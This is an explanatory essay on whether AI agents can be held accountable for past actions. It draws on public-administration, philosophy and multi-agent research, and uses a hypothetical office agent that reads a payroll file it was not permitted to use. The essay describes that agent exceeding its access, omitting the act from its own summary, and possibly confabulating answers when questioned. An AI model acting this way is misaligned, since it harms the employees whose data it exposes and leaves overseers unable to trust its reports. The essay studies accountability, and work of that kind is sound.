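# Can an AI System Account for Its Past Actions? Explanation, Questioning and Accountability

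## What giving an account involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, send messages and run programs. Companies give agents office work, coding and research, often for hours at a time without supervision. When an agent does something it had no permission to do, people tend to ask it what it did and why, and it usually replies at once and in good prose. The idea of accountability is much older than AI agents. It developed around officials and professionals who had to explain their conduct to someone who could question them and act on the answer.

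Suppose a company has an agent that prepares routine reports overnight. One evening a manager asks it for a headcount by department. The agent has permission to use the staff directory but not the payroll file. However, somebody has set the access rights on the shared folder too loosely, so nothing technical stops the agent from opening the file. The next morning the payroll manager asks, "Did you open the payroll file last night, and why?"

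### An actor, a forum and three stages

The most workable definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted a way to tell whether the bodies of the European Union answer to anyone, but found that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition is narrow and involves two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation and a justification of its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. In the office case, the payroll manager is the forum and the agent is provisionally the actor, because philosophers and lawyers disagree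 over whether a machine can be one.

On this definition, the actor begins its account by supplying information about its tasks, its procedures or their outcomes, and after a failure it adds explanations and justifications. In the office, this stage should have come before the payroll manager's question. The agent ended its night's work with a short summary, and if that summary mentioned the headcount but left out the payroll file, the agent had failed to inform properly before anyone asked a question. Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to offer whatever account it likes. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a summary whose contents the agent chooses itself.

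Questioning comes next. The forum can challenge the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and the payroll manager does both in one sentence. By asking "did you open it", she tests whether the summary was complete, and by asking "why", she questions whether the agent had a legitimate reason to be in the file. She can also ask which rows it read, whether any salary figures ended up in the report, and who told it that it could use that folder. Being open to such questions is called "answerability" in English, and the Dutch word for accountability, *verantwoording*, contains the same idea. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, traces it to *antwoorden*, to answer. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, reviewed the many competing taxonomies of accountability and found some sense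 of answerability at the core of each.

The last stage is judgement, with possible consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether this belongs in the definition, since one could say that reporting and debating are enough. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often gets results without formal power to punish, and because a forum may also approve or reward. The forum need not impose the consequences itself; an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. The payroll manager could withdraw the agent's access to the folder, ask for its replacement, or report the matter to whoever handles data protection. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend an actor's decisions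 among the consequences, so withdrawing access at least resembles one. It is less clear that losing access is a consequence *for the agent* in the way that a reprimand is for a clerk.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Other people contributed to the payroll episode. Somebody set the folder's access rights, somebody worded the request for a headcount, and some company built the agent. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it existed in software long before agents did. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a subroutine crashed because a number was too large for its format. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility over several functions in the programme, many of which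 could have caught the fault, and no individual was held directly responsible.

Kroll uses the case to distinguish terms that people often use interchangeably. *Responsibility* ties an outcome to someone because they caused it, were at fault, or had a duty. In the office, these grounds can apply to different parties. The agent caused the exposure of the salaries by requesting the file, whoever set the access rights may be at fault, and the payroll manager has a duty to protect salary data even when nothing goes wrong. *Accountability* also requires a particular person or body to answer to. Kroll gives the example of a judge, who has a duty to instruct the jury but does not answer to any specific body for doing so.

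*Liability* is a debt to a person who has suffered harm. The European Space Agency bore the cost of the lost rocket, no matter how unclear it was who inside the project was accountable. By the same logic, the company might owe its employees compensation for the exposed salaries even if nobody ever finds out why the agent opened the file, but paying them would not answer the payroll manager's question.

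*Transparency* is probably the word people most often mistake for accountability. Suppose the company published every record of what its agent did. Bovens would say that the records would give a forum material to work with but would not create one, since openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Williams and colleagues say that an operator pushes information out in advance for whoever may want it, whereas a person who wants to challenge what a system did, like the payroll manager, has to pull information out of it. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or never act on them.

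### What "why" asks for

The second half of the payroll question, "Why did you open it?", is ambiguous. The person asking may want a cause, a defence of the act, or a reason to be lenient with whoever did it.

An *explanation* gives the cause of an act. Perhaps the agent searched the folder for "staff", and the payroll file came up first. If that is what led to the request, the explanation is faithful, and it neither defends the act nor plays it down. How detailed an explanation must be depends on the forum. Kroll notes that nobody asks a human official which neurons fired; bureaucracies use selective, contrastive explanations. Likewise, the payroll manager wants to know why the agent opened this file instead of the directory, and a list of the billions of numbers inside the model would not help her.

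J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57) is the classic treatment of the difference between justifying an action and excusing it. To *justify* an action, Austin writes, is to admit doing it and argue that it was a good, sensible or permissible thing to do. To *excuse* it is to admit that it was bad but argue that it is not quite fair to say baldly that the person did it, because, for example, there was an accident, a slip or a nudge from someone else. In his example, someone who drops a tea-tray might justify it by saying "An emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp". If the agent says "The directory was out of date and only the payroll file had the right numbers", it is attempting a justification. "The folder let me in, and nothing marked the file as confidential" is an excuse. It leaves open the charge that the agent should have checked, which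 fits Austin's remark that few excuses get anybody off completely.

The border between justifications and excuses is not always sharp. Austin was unsure where to put a plea of provocation, and Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have found it hard to agree on what the difference is. For the payroll case, the more important difference is whether the reply depends on what caused the action. A justification can hold up even if the agent thought of it only afterwards. If company rules allow the use of payroll data when the directory is out of date, then opening the file was permissible, whatever led the agent to do it. Accepting an excuse, however, means accepting a causal claim. The missing confidentiality mark reduces the blame only if the agent would have left a marked file unopened.

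None of this guarantees that people will check the causal claim. Sociologists have studied excuses and justifications as moves in conversation, and *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) defines an account as a statement made to explain untoward behaviour and to "bridge the gap between actions and expectations". A false statement can bridge that gap. Language models learn from human writing, including many excuses and justifications that readers found acceptable, so one should expect their replies to at least sound like good accounts.

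### How the agent works

The agent's reply comes from a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file, but it can write a fixed-format request to open one. An ordinary program called the harness reads the request, sends it to the right tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the work is done.

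*Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post about its hosted service for agents built on its model Claude, describes a system that keeps these parts separate. Besides the harness, the system has a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files, and a session, which is a log of everything that happened. The harness writes events to the log as the loop runs. The log is append-only, meaning that new entries go at the end and old ones are left unchanged. Every tool has the same interface, which takes a name and an input and returns a string of text.

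On the night in question, the loop may have gone like this. The harness passed the model the request for a headcount and a description of the tools. The model wrote a few lines of reasoning (chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts or answers), then a tool call to list the shared folder. The listing included the payroll file. The model wrote another line or two and a call to read that file, and the harness fetched it and added its contents to the text. Some steps later, the model produced the headcount and a closing summary.

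All the text a model is working from must fit in its *context window*, which is finite. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, notes that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that the quality of the model's work declines well before that. Anthropic describes the usual remedies: compaction, in which the model saves a summary of the window and continues from it; trimming, which removes selected material such as old tool results and reasoning; and memory files, in which the model writes notes for later. Anthropic calls the choice of what to keep irreversible and concedes that it is difficult to know which text later steps will need. In the payroll case, the old tool results include the contents of the file, and the old reasoning includes whatever the model wrote just before requesting it. If a harness trims this material without storing it elsewhere, it removes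 some of the best evidence on both halves of the payroll manager's question.

### What it can draw on the next morning

When asked about a past action, an AI agent can draw on the text still in its context window, records it can look up, and its general knowledge of how such systems behave.

If the session is still open and has been short, the window contains the record of the whole night, and the model can find its request for the payroll file there. After compaction, that request may be missing. slhck.info's *Agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (2026), a developer's notes on working with coding agents, describes the difficulty of seeing what a summary has kept and discarded when returning to a compacted session. If the summary reads "compiled headcount from company records", the window describes last night without mentioning the payroll file, and a mistaken "no" is consistent with all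 the information the model has.

Stored records can fix this. Anthropic's design includes a function that lets the model fetch parts of the session log, such as the few events before a particular moment. That would quickly settle the question of the payroll file, if the agent has such a function and the model uses it before answering. Other records are weaker. AI Engineer (2026) describes a common pattern for long coding projects in which every new session starts by reading a progress file written by earlier sessions. If last night's session left the payroll file out of its notes, this morning's session can't learn about it from the progress file. The pattern also uses a Git repository, which records changes to files, but opening a file doesn't change it and so leaves no trace there.

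Sometimes there is neither text nor record. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes a post in which Anthropic writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani repeats the company's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened earlier. The comparison works only up to a point, because an engineer who was at home last night knows that she was and would say so. When someone addresses a model in a new session as "you" and assumes it was there, it produces a reply that suits the question. It might say "Yes, I opened it to check the headcount against the directory, and I should have asked first" or "No, I only use files that I have permission to use", and it could produce either reply without any facts about last night. The model can also give the right answer,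 which is that it has no record of the earlier session and would need to look, but nothing in how it works ensures that it will.

Psychologists use the word "confabulation" when a person gives a false account without access to the real cause or any intent to deceive, and the word fits here fairly well. The payroll manager also faces the difficulty that a guess may be correct. In the invented case, "yes" is true, but the answer would read the same if the model had made it up.

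Even in an unbroken session, the window holds only text. It does not record the numerical processing inside the model that led from seeing the folder listing to asking for the payroll file. Could the model report on that processing directly? *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cites a definition by Comsa and Shanahan (2024), on which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. An answer pieced together from the transcript is, in a sense, causally linked to last night's processing, which produced the transcript, but a colleague could have pieced together the same answer from the same transcript. The essay therefore emphasizes the need to specify which kinds of causal link should count.

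### The log, the narrated history and the direct answer

An investigator in the payroll case might therefore have three kinds of material, which differ in who wrote them and when.

The harness automatically writes the *log* as events happen. An entry would give the time, the name of the file and the model's request, which is enough to answer "did you open it". But if the agent wrote a small script that opened the payroll file, the log may show only that the agent ran a script, and the investigator would have to check the file server's own records. A log may also contain the model's chain of thought, which is good evidence of what the model wrote but doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gave were the real cause. Kroll sets three requirements for a record that supports oversight: it must be faithful to what happened, it must stay intact until somebody reviews it, and reviewers must be able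 to verify both. A log that the agent could edit would fail the last two, and engineers have several ways to prevent the agent from changing it.

The *narrated history* is the model's own prose account of a night or a session. Examples include the closing summary, the compaction summary and the progress file, although the reader of the last two is usually the agent itself. A narrated history can show what a log shows badly, such as how the steps fitted together and what the work was for. It might mention the payroll file and even give a reason. If it doesn't mention the file, that proves nothing, because the model chose what to include and could leave the file out without writing anything false.

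The model also writes the *direct answer*, but only when somebody asks, and possibly in a session that contains none of last night's text. A summary can leave out the payroll file, but the question "did you open it?" requires a yes, a no or an admission that the agent cannot tell, and the investigator can check any of these against the log. The agent's explanation of why it acted is much harder to check, since the log may contain nothing to compare it with. If the log is missing, she has only the summary and the answer, and their agreement is weak evidence because the same model wrote both and may have read the summary just before answering.

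## Arguments over whether a machine can be accountable

So far the payroll manager has questioned the agent as though it could owe her an answer. Many philosophers and lawyers think that only people and organisations can be accountable, so they would tell her to question somebody else. Some computer scientists disagree, and have tried to work out what a program would need to give accounts and ask for them. Other researchers accept that a machine cannot be accountable but still want it to answer questions, as part of how the people behind it account for what it did.

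### Machines that give and demand accounts

The case that a machine can be accountable comes mainly from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs with separate tasks and partial information work together. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, give the example of a cash machine made of two programs. One deals with the customer, and the other, a parser, turns the typed amount into a number. If a customer types "one hundred" instead of "100", the parser fails. When the other program asks why, the parser can only report that it found a letter at the start of the text. This is correct but nearly useless, because the parser has no information about who typed the text or what the number was for. The program that deals with the customer has that information, and once it receives the report, it can ask the customer for the amount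 in digits.

For Baldoni and colleagues, an explanation has little value until it reaches a party that can interpret it, and accountability is the arrangement that delivers it. In their model, an account-taker may legitimately ask for an account under agreed conditions, and an account-giver must supply one. The account-giver must also have control over the process in question, but only in the weak sense of having taken part in it or being able to get the facts from others who did. The model is meant to help an organisation learn from failures and doesn't require anyone to deserve blame, which they regard as only part of what accountability involves.

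*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, lists what a program would need to play this role. The agent should recognise when others have expectations of it, and expect to answer for failures. It should keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer later questions. It should be able to sustain an argument in which someone challenges its plans and norms, and to change them as a result. If its actions affect people, it should also take their values into account. The payroll agent is good at sustaining an argument but does badly on most of the other requirements. Its record of its own reasoning may be gone by morning, and a correction from the payroll manager will probably be lost when the session ends unless someone stores it.

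Cranefield and Oren (2026) give the most developed version of the proposal in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. They imagine robots from several countries working together after an earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, takes a detour and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies are hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow such a request only if the map is at least a day old, even for an urgent mission, and that its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies.

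Later, the operator also has to give an account. The operator had postponed the drones' maintenance to get fresher maps, and several drones stopped working. A supervisor discovers that the operator never consulted a technician. In this story, people and machines take turns giving accounts, and most of the accounts lead to a change in the rules rather than a punishment.

The robot example is only a story, and Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda, not a working system. Applying the example to the payroll case raises a bigger problem. The robot's answer is valuable because the rule it cites actually determined what it did. This is possible in an agent that chooses its actions by consulting explicit goals, plans and norms, the kind this research tradition mostly concerns. A language model could produce the same sentence about the age of a map even if no such rule had influenced its actions.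 Cranefield and Oren do suggest using language models as advisers in accountability processes, but they list reducing hallucinations, or confident false statements, among the problems still to solve.

### Machines as evidence about people

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written with lawyers on whether AI systems should count as legal persons, answers the title question of *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018) with "We can't." She argues that people invented law to hold humans accountable, and that its penalties are meant mainly to dissuade. She gives the example of the very large award against McDonald's to a woman whom its coffee had badly burned. A smaller sum, in her view, would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler. Jail and public disgrace work on people because humans, like other social animals, have a deep aversion to isolation and loss of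 power. An AI system has no such aversion, so no penalty a court can impose will matter to it in the way it would to a human.

Bryson thinks it can be easier to hold people accountable for an AI system than for what happens inside an ordinary organisation. Developers can document how they built and trained the system, and the system can log its decisions and what it perceived when it made them. She compares such logs to a company's account books, which help an auditor hold the executives to account, rather than the books themselves. In the payroll case, she would want to see the log and have whoever decided to let the agent run unsupervised answer for what it contains.

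Kroll's requirements that records be faithful, intact and open to verification fit this view well. They are requirements for evidence, and they make sense only if some person or body will later examine it. The agent's own reply is then also evidence, but weaker evidence than the log.

Someone might object that a statement is different from a log entry because the speaker vouches for it. A colleague who tells the payroll manager "I never opened that file" will be in trouble if the claim is false. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) applies this point to machines. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a responsibility to justify it. The paper argues that if machines cannot be held responsible, this limits how their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. On this view, nobody vouches for the agent's "no" unless the company is prepared to do so.

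### Answering as shared work

The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos accept that an AI system does not meet the conditions for being accountable. The University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* describes their project, which nevertheless tries to design systems for dialogue. The project starts from the idea that being responsible largely means being answerable to others. The team asked what the law and morality demand of those who build, use and regulate AI, what kinds of answers people expect, and how technology could help. It wrote a handbook for organisations and built a prototype dialogue tool, which might narrow the distance between large organisations and the vulnerable people their systems can harm.

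The project owes part of its approach to Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. In *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023) trace a change of emphasis to his work in 2020. Most explainable AI researchers start from the system and try to make it intelligible. Coeckelbergh starts from the "patients of responsibility", the people on the receiving end of what a system does. In the payroll case these are primarily the employees whose salaries the agent read, and their questions may differ from the payroll manager's. An employee may want to know who has seen her salary and who will prevent a repetition, but care little which search term led to the file.

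This approach has the advantage of not needing to settle what the machine is. A company could let the agent answer the factual questions, provided that it checks the answers against the log and that a named person answers for the rest. The obvious risk is that the company will provide the agent but not the named person. Someone who has received a fluent explanation and an apology from a machine may not realise that no human has read her complaint. The term "vulnerability gap", from Vallor and her colleague Tillmann Vierkant, helps to explain why this matters. *The Vulnerability Gap*, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' description of a doctoral project at Edinburgh, presents it as a critical imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. The employee is vulnerable to what the system does, but the system isn't vulnerable to anything she does or says.

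### The argument from sanction

That imbalance is also behind the main argument against machine accountability. Bryson gives a version of it in terms of dissuasion, and it has a simple general form:

- An actor is accountable only if a forum can sanction it.
- A forum can sanction an actor only if the actor has something to lose.
- A machine has nothing to lose.

It follows that a machine is not accountable. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

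Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says there is no accountability without a sanction, because understanding what an AI did is not enough to correct the imbalance of power between the AI and its users. Others recognise degrees of accountability. Cranefield and Oren cite Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, in which an institution has to answer, and "hard" accountability, in which somebody can also punish it or make it pay compensation. They also borrow a list of four remedies from work on public services, only one of which is a sanction: putting the error right, compensating those it harmed, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. If the vendor retrained the payroll agent to stop at files it had no permission to read, for example, that would help to guarantee non-repetition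 without a sanction.

However, if a regulator could question a bank and recommend improvements, but never fine it or restrict its business, most people would think it had only part of the power that accountability requires. It seems reasonable to accept the premise for hard accountability and reject it for soft.

The claim that a sanction needs an actor with something to lose is harder to assess. Kun holds that reward and punishment are only tools, and that the real goal of accountability is to steer actors towards good behaviour in future. If so, retraining seems to be a counterexample, since it can steer a system without hurting it. But a mechanic who repairs a car's brakes also improves their future behaviour, and nobody thinks the mechanic has held the brakes to account. Accountability also works through anticipation, which the repair lacks. Officials change their policies because they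 foresee how a forum will judge them, so much of a sanction's effect comes before anyone has done anything wrong.

Some machines could anticipate a sanction. Cranefield and colleagues describe a rational agent that devotes more resources to the goals for which it is accountable, because it expects questions and possible penalties if it fails. It has something to lose in the limited sense that its design makes it avoid a certain penalty. Bryson, however, says that it is easy to write a program that contains the line "Don't put me in jail!", but that this isn't the aversion that runs through a whole human being. She gives the example of a smartphone fitted with a timer and a bomb so that it blows up after five minutes alone. The explosion would damage the phone far more than ten minutes of loneliness hurts a person, but she suggests that none of the phone's components would care.

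The bomb example works against phones, because nothing in a phone that makes choices takes the bomb into account. It doesn't quite work against a planning agent, which factors the penalty into every choice. If dissuasion is what matters, as Bryson maintains, suffering may not be necessary.

An agent built on a language model is a different case. Its output may change if its instructions mention a penalty, because it learned from text in which people respond to penalties, but that could be mere sensitivity to wording. It is also hard to identify anything that could bear the loss. The session that opened the payroll file is over. The underlying model serves many other customers, and the vendor can keep a copy of the old version after retraining it, since, as Bryson points out, anything digital can be backed up. Some political scientists count removing a delegated power, such as the agent's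 access to the folder, as a sanction, but as far as anyone can tell, this would not leave any later session worse off in a way that matters to it.

Defenders of machine accountability point out that corporations have no bodies or feelings either, yet courts regularly sanction them. Bryson answers that such sanctions work only insofar as the people who control the corporation suffer when it does wrong. They fail against shell companies, whose owners let the shell go bankrupt and carry on. Similarly, withdrawing an AI agent from service can be an effective penalty, but it penalizes the vendor, which loses a customer. The corporate comparison therefore supports Bryson's position more than her opponents'.

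She does not claim that machines could never have anything to lose. Designers would have to decide to give a machine an aversion to isolation or loss, and she asks what right anyone would have to make a product that can suffer. So the last premise is about the systems people have built and perhaps ought to build. It looks true of the agents now doing office work, or at least nobody has given a good reason to doubt it. The argument then succeeds against hard accountability for these agents but leaves open whether they can inform and answer.

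### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, and called this the *responsibility gap*. Ordinarily, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does, because one of them can predict and control it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have foreseen. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for conduct over which they had too little control, and if the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Hatherall and colleagues summarise the causes as a lack of human control, human knowledge, or both. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that the gap opens once one denies that the machine is a moral agent, so those who accept the argument from sanction can't ignore the gap.

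*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) finds it hard to make a clear case against any particular party, whether the institution that uses an automated decision system or the team that builds it. In the payroll case, the company could say that it had no way to predict that the agent would open the file, and the vendor could say that it knew nothing about the folder.

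Several philosophers suspect that the supposed responsibility gap is nothing new. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Committees can produce a similar gap without machines. If each member ranks job candidates separately on several criteria and a procedure combines the rankings, it can be hard to say which member is responsible for the choice. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports another worry, that some alleged gaps are just accidents. For example, nobody is responsible when lightning strikes a house, and nobody thinks this leaves a gap that needs filling.

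As described, the payroll episode is mostly a case of many hands. Someone set the access rights too loosely, and a competent person could have noticed. The episode would be closer to Matthias's gap if the rights had been correct, the company had tested the agent carefully, and the agent had still reached the file by a route nobody had thought of. Even then, someone chose to run a partly unpredictable system overnight without supervision, and Bryson would hold that person responsible for taking the risk. Whether that is fair depends on how large the risk looked at the time. If it looked small, Matthias's point still partly holds.

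A system that can answer but not be punished does not close the gap, because its answers don't put anyone in a position to bear the blame. But it can supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose the agent correctly reports that it opens any file whose name matches its search. If the company then changes nothing, it can't plead ignorance the next time. A false answer leads people to repair something that wasn't broken and to believe they have regained control.

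### Answerable but not accountable

David Shoemaker, a philosopher who works on moral responsibility, holds that a person can be *answerable* for an act without being *accountable* for it. She is answerable if it makes sense to ask what reasons she saw for choosing the act over the alternatives. She is accountable if it makes sense to respond to how she treated others with resentment, indignation or a sanction, which requires that she be able to recognise that other people have claims on her.

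This distinction seems to fit a talking machine. The payroll agent would be answerable but not accountable. The payroll manager could ask for its reasons, find them bad and have someone correct them, but would see no point in resenting the agent.

However, to be answerable in Shoemaker's sense, a person must give the reasons on which they acted, not just any reply. Cranefield and colleagues quote a similar view from the philosophical literature, on which people are responsible for an act if it is connected to their "capacity for evaluative judgment" in a way that opens them to demands for justification. If the agent opened the file because its name came first in a list, and the next morning composed a reason about the age of the staff directory, it has answered without being answerable in this sense. Whether the agent is answerable depends on how its replies are connected to its conduct,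 however fluent they are, and researchers can investigate that connection.

The distinction also explains some of the disagreement about the responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate repeats an old dispute over how important the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, are to responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility is essentially a matter of deserving resentment will believe that machines leave a gap, while someone who thinks it is mainly a matter of giving reasons and improving will believe that good answers from the machine or the people who run it can close much of that gap.

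Kun thinks that today's AI too often fails every part of the test, because people cannot question it or discuss its conduct with it, "let alone sanction it". His example is a proprietary algorithm that the Houston school district used to evaluate teachers by their pupils' test scores. The district used the evaluations in decisions on pay and dismissal, although neither it nor the teachers could find out how the algorithm arrived at them. It took about a decade for the teachers to win in court and the district to stop using the algorithm.

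Even Kun's example of success was incomplete. Independent researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm, and checked, among other things, whether it correctly tested its models for unequal hiring rates between groups. The company supplied information, passed the audit, and would have had 30 days to correct any faults before publication. But the auditors formed their judgement among themselves, and Kun observes that the process skipped the stage of debate, which he says research on AI accountability seldom addresses. The auditors put their questions to the company's staff, not to the algorithm.

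Kun's verdict needs some adjustment for agents built on language models, though his complaint about sanctions applies to them unchanged. The payroll manager can question her agent and argue with it for as long as she likes, which the Houston teachers could not do with the system in their case. It is less clear whether this makes her much better off. Kun complains of AI systems that misrepresent what they are doing and why when questioned, and a false answer can be worse than none if she believes it.

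### The facts that blame depends on

Even if the machine can never be blamed, the payroll manager still needs to know how bad the act was, if only to decide how to treat the people who deployed the machine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for this, and expect it to be useful for AI agents as well as people. It helps here because it makes explicit which facts a judgement of blame requires.

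The idea is to compare what the actor did with what it could have done instead. Call the act *a*, an alternative *a′* and the bad outcome *φ*. The first quantity is how much more likely the act made the outcome:

δ = max(0, probability of φ given a − probability of φ given a′)

If the alternative would have been at least as likely to lead to the outcome, δ is zero, and so is the blame relative to that alternative. But a difference in probability is not enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, the highest possible value, yet people do not usually blame Bob. The formula therefore reduces blame when the alternative would have cost the actor more than the act did:

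degree of blame = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here *c* is the expected cost of an action, such as effort, time or danger, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. A larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse. The overall degree of blame for the act is the highest value across all the alternatives.

In the payroll file example, the bad outcome is that the agent reads individual salaries without permission. Before opening the file, the agent has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that it contains individual salaries. Opening it takes 1 unit of effort and delay, and *N* is 10. These numbers are invented.

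| Alternative to opening the file | Probability of the outcome | Cost | Calculation | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the staff directory and check it for gaps | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × (10 − 2) / 10 | 0.72 |
| Ask the manager and wait until morning | 0 | 6 | 0.9 × (10 − 5) / 10 | 0.45 |
| Abandon the headcount | 0 | 9 | 0.9 × (10 − 8) / 10 | 0.18 |

The degree of blame for opening the file is 0.72, because the agent had a fairly easy way to avoid it. If the directory was offline that night, the figure falls to 0.45. If the directory was available but the agent had good reason to think the file had only a 20 per cent chance of containing salaries, it falls to 0.16. If the company regards salary data as so sensitive that inconvenience is hardly an excuse, it might set *N* at 100, which raises the original figure to about 0.88.

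An account therefore has to include the act, the alternatives, their drawbacks and what the agent believed. The log can establish the act, and it can establish most of the alternatives if it contains the folder listing, the available tools and any error messages from the directory. Assessing the drawbacks depends partly on recorded facts, such as the deadline in the manager's request, and partly on judgement. Cranefield and Oren, taking a different approach, reach a similar list. They want an agent to keep a trace of the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options it considered and those it took, its justifications, and the results.

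Belief is the hardest to establish. A language model does not keep a readable table of probabilities, and what it wrote before acting may not reflect whatever led it to act. But the formula does not always require the actor's real beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings about it, and they would judge him by the probability he should have had. The same standard would apply if the agent claimed that it had expected nothing but names in a file called "payroll". The payroll manager could reject that excuse by checking the log for the text the agent had in front of it, without knowing what went on inside the model.

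The formula leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, an actor intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. If the agent would not have opened the payroll file when it already knew the headcount, then it intended to learn the headcount, and reading the salaries was a side effect. This test is hypothetical for a human employee, but an investigator can run it on an AI agent by restoring the original text, adding the headcount and running the agent again, preferably many times, since its output varies. The results may well be better evidence than the agent's own account of what it intended. However, the definition assumes that the actor maximises expected utility, which is a doubtful description of a language model.

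The same calculation works for everybody else involved. If leaving the folder open gave a 30 per cent chance that the agent would read salaries without permission, and restricting it would have reduced this to zero at an extra cost of 1 unit, then with *N* at 10 the administrator's degree of blame is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so the administrator's 0.27 does not reduce the agent's 0.72. They can also all be low, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Each fisherman's own restraint would probably have made no difference, but as a group they could have prevented the collapse and bear a degree of blame close to 1. To apply this to the payroll case, the manager would need to know what the administrator, the vendor and whoever approved the overnight runs each expected the others to do. The agent is unlikely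 to have this information, so the manager will have to ask them.

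## Systems built to answer for their past actions

For more than fifty years, some programs have been able to give correct reasons for what they did. The early ones chose their actions by working through explicit goals, so they could look up the reason for an act much as they looked up other stored facts, such as the colour of a block. A language model doesn't choose its actions from a stored list of goals, so engineers who want it to answer for them have had to add external records.

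### SHRDLU and its goals

Around 1970, Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm and discussed them with a person at a keyboard. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), Winograd credited SHRDLU with "a simple model of its own mentality" because it could discuss its plans and actions as well as carry them out.

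*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample conversation in which the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. To build it, the program's arm has to move a green pyramid off one of the red blocks, a small cube. Later the user asks why the program picked up the pyramid, and asks why again after each answer. The answers are, in order, to get rid of it, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, and to build the stack. When the user asks once more, the program replies, "Because you asked me to."

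SHRDLU could do this because it pursued every goal by setting up smaller goals. Winograd gives the example of a command to grasp one block, B1, while the hand is still holding another, B2. At the moment when the hand starts to move, the active goals are:

- grasp B1
  - get rid of B2
    - put B2 on the table
      - put B2 at a particular free spot
        - move the hand to that spot

If the user asks why the program put B2 on the table, it finds the goal that called for this step and answers that it was to get rid of B2. If the user asks "why" again, the program goes up one more level and answers that it was to grasp B1. If the user asks "how", the program goes down a level instead and describes the smaller goals that the goal in question called directly.

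These answers are faithful by design, because the goals that the program looks up are the ones that moved the arm. Without the goal of clearing the red cube, it would not have moved the pyramid. The same memory lets it reject questions with false premises. When the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies, "I can't explain a non-existent event." A payroll agent in a new session has no such memory, and may well supply a reason for whatever the question assumes.

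SHRDLU had only limited information about itself, however. It kept only selected parts of the goal tree, which recorded the purpose of an act but not why the program chose one option over another. For example, the user had allowed either a green cube or a pyramid, and the program used a cube. The only reason the tree recorded for that choice was "to build the stack". The program also couldn't inspect its own code. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no example on the table and answered that it didn't know, although its own programs ultimately determined what it could do. The chain of reasons also ended with the user's request. That was enough in a world where every user could order any block moved, but the payroll manager would also ask whether the person who made the request had the right to make it.

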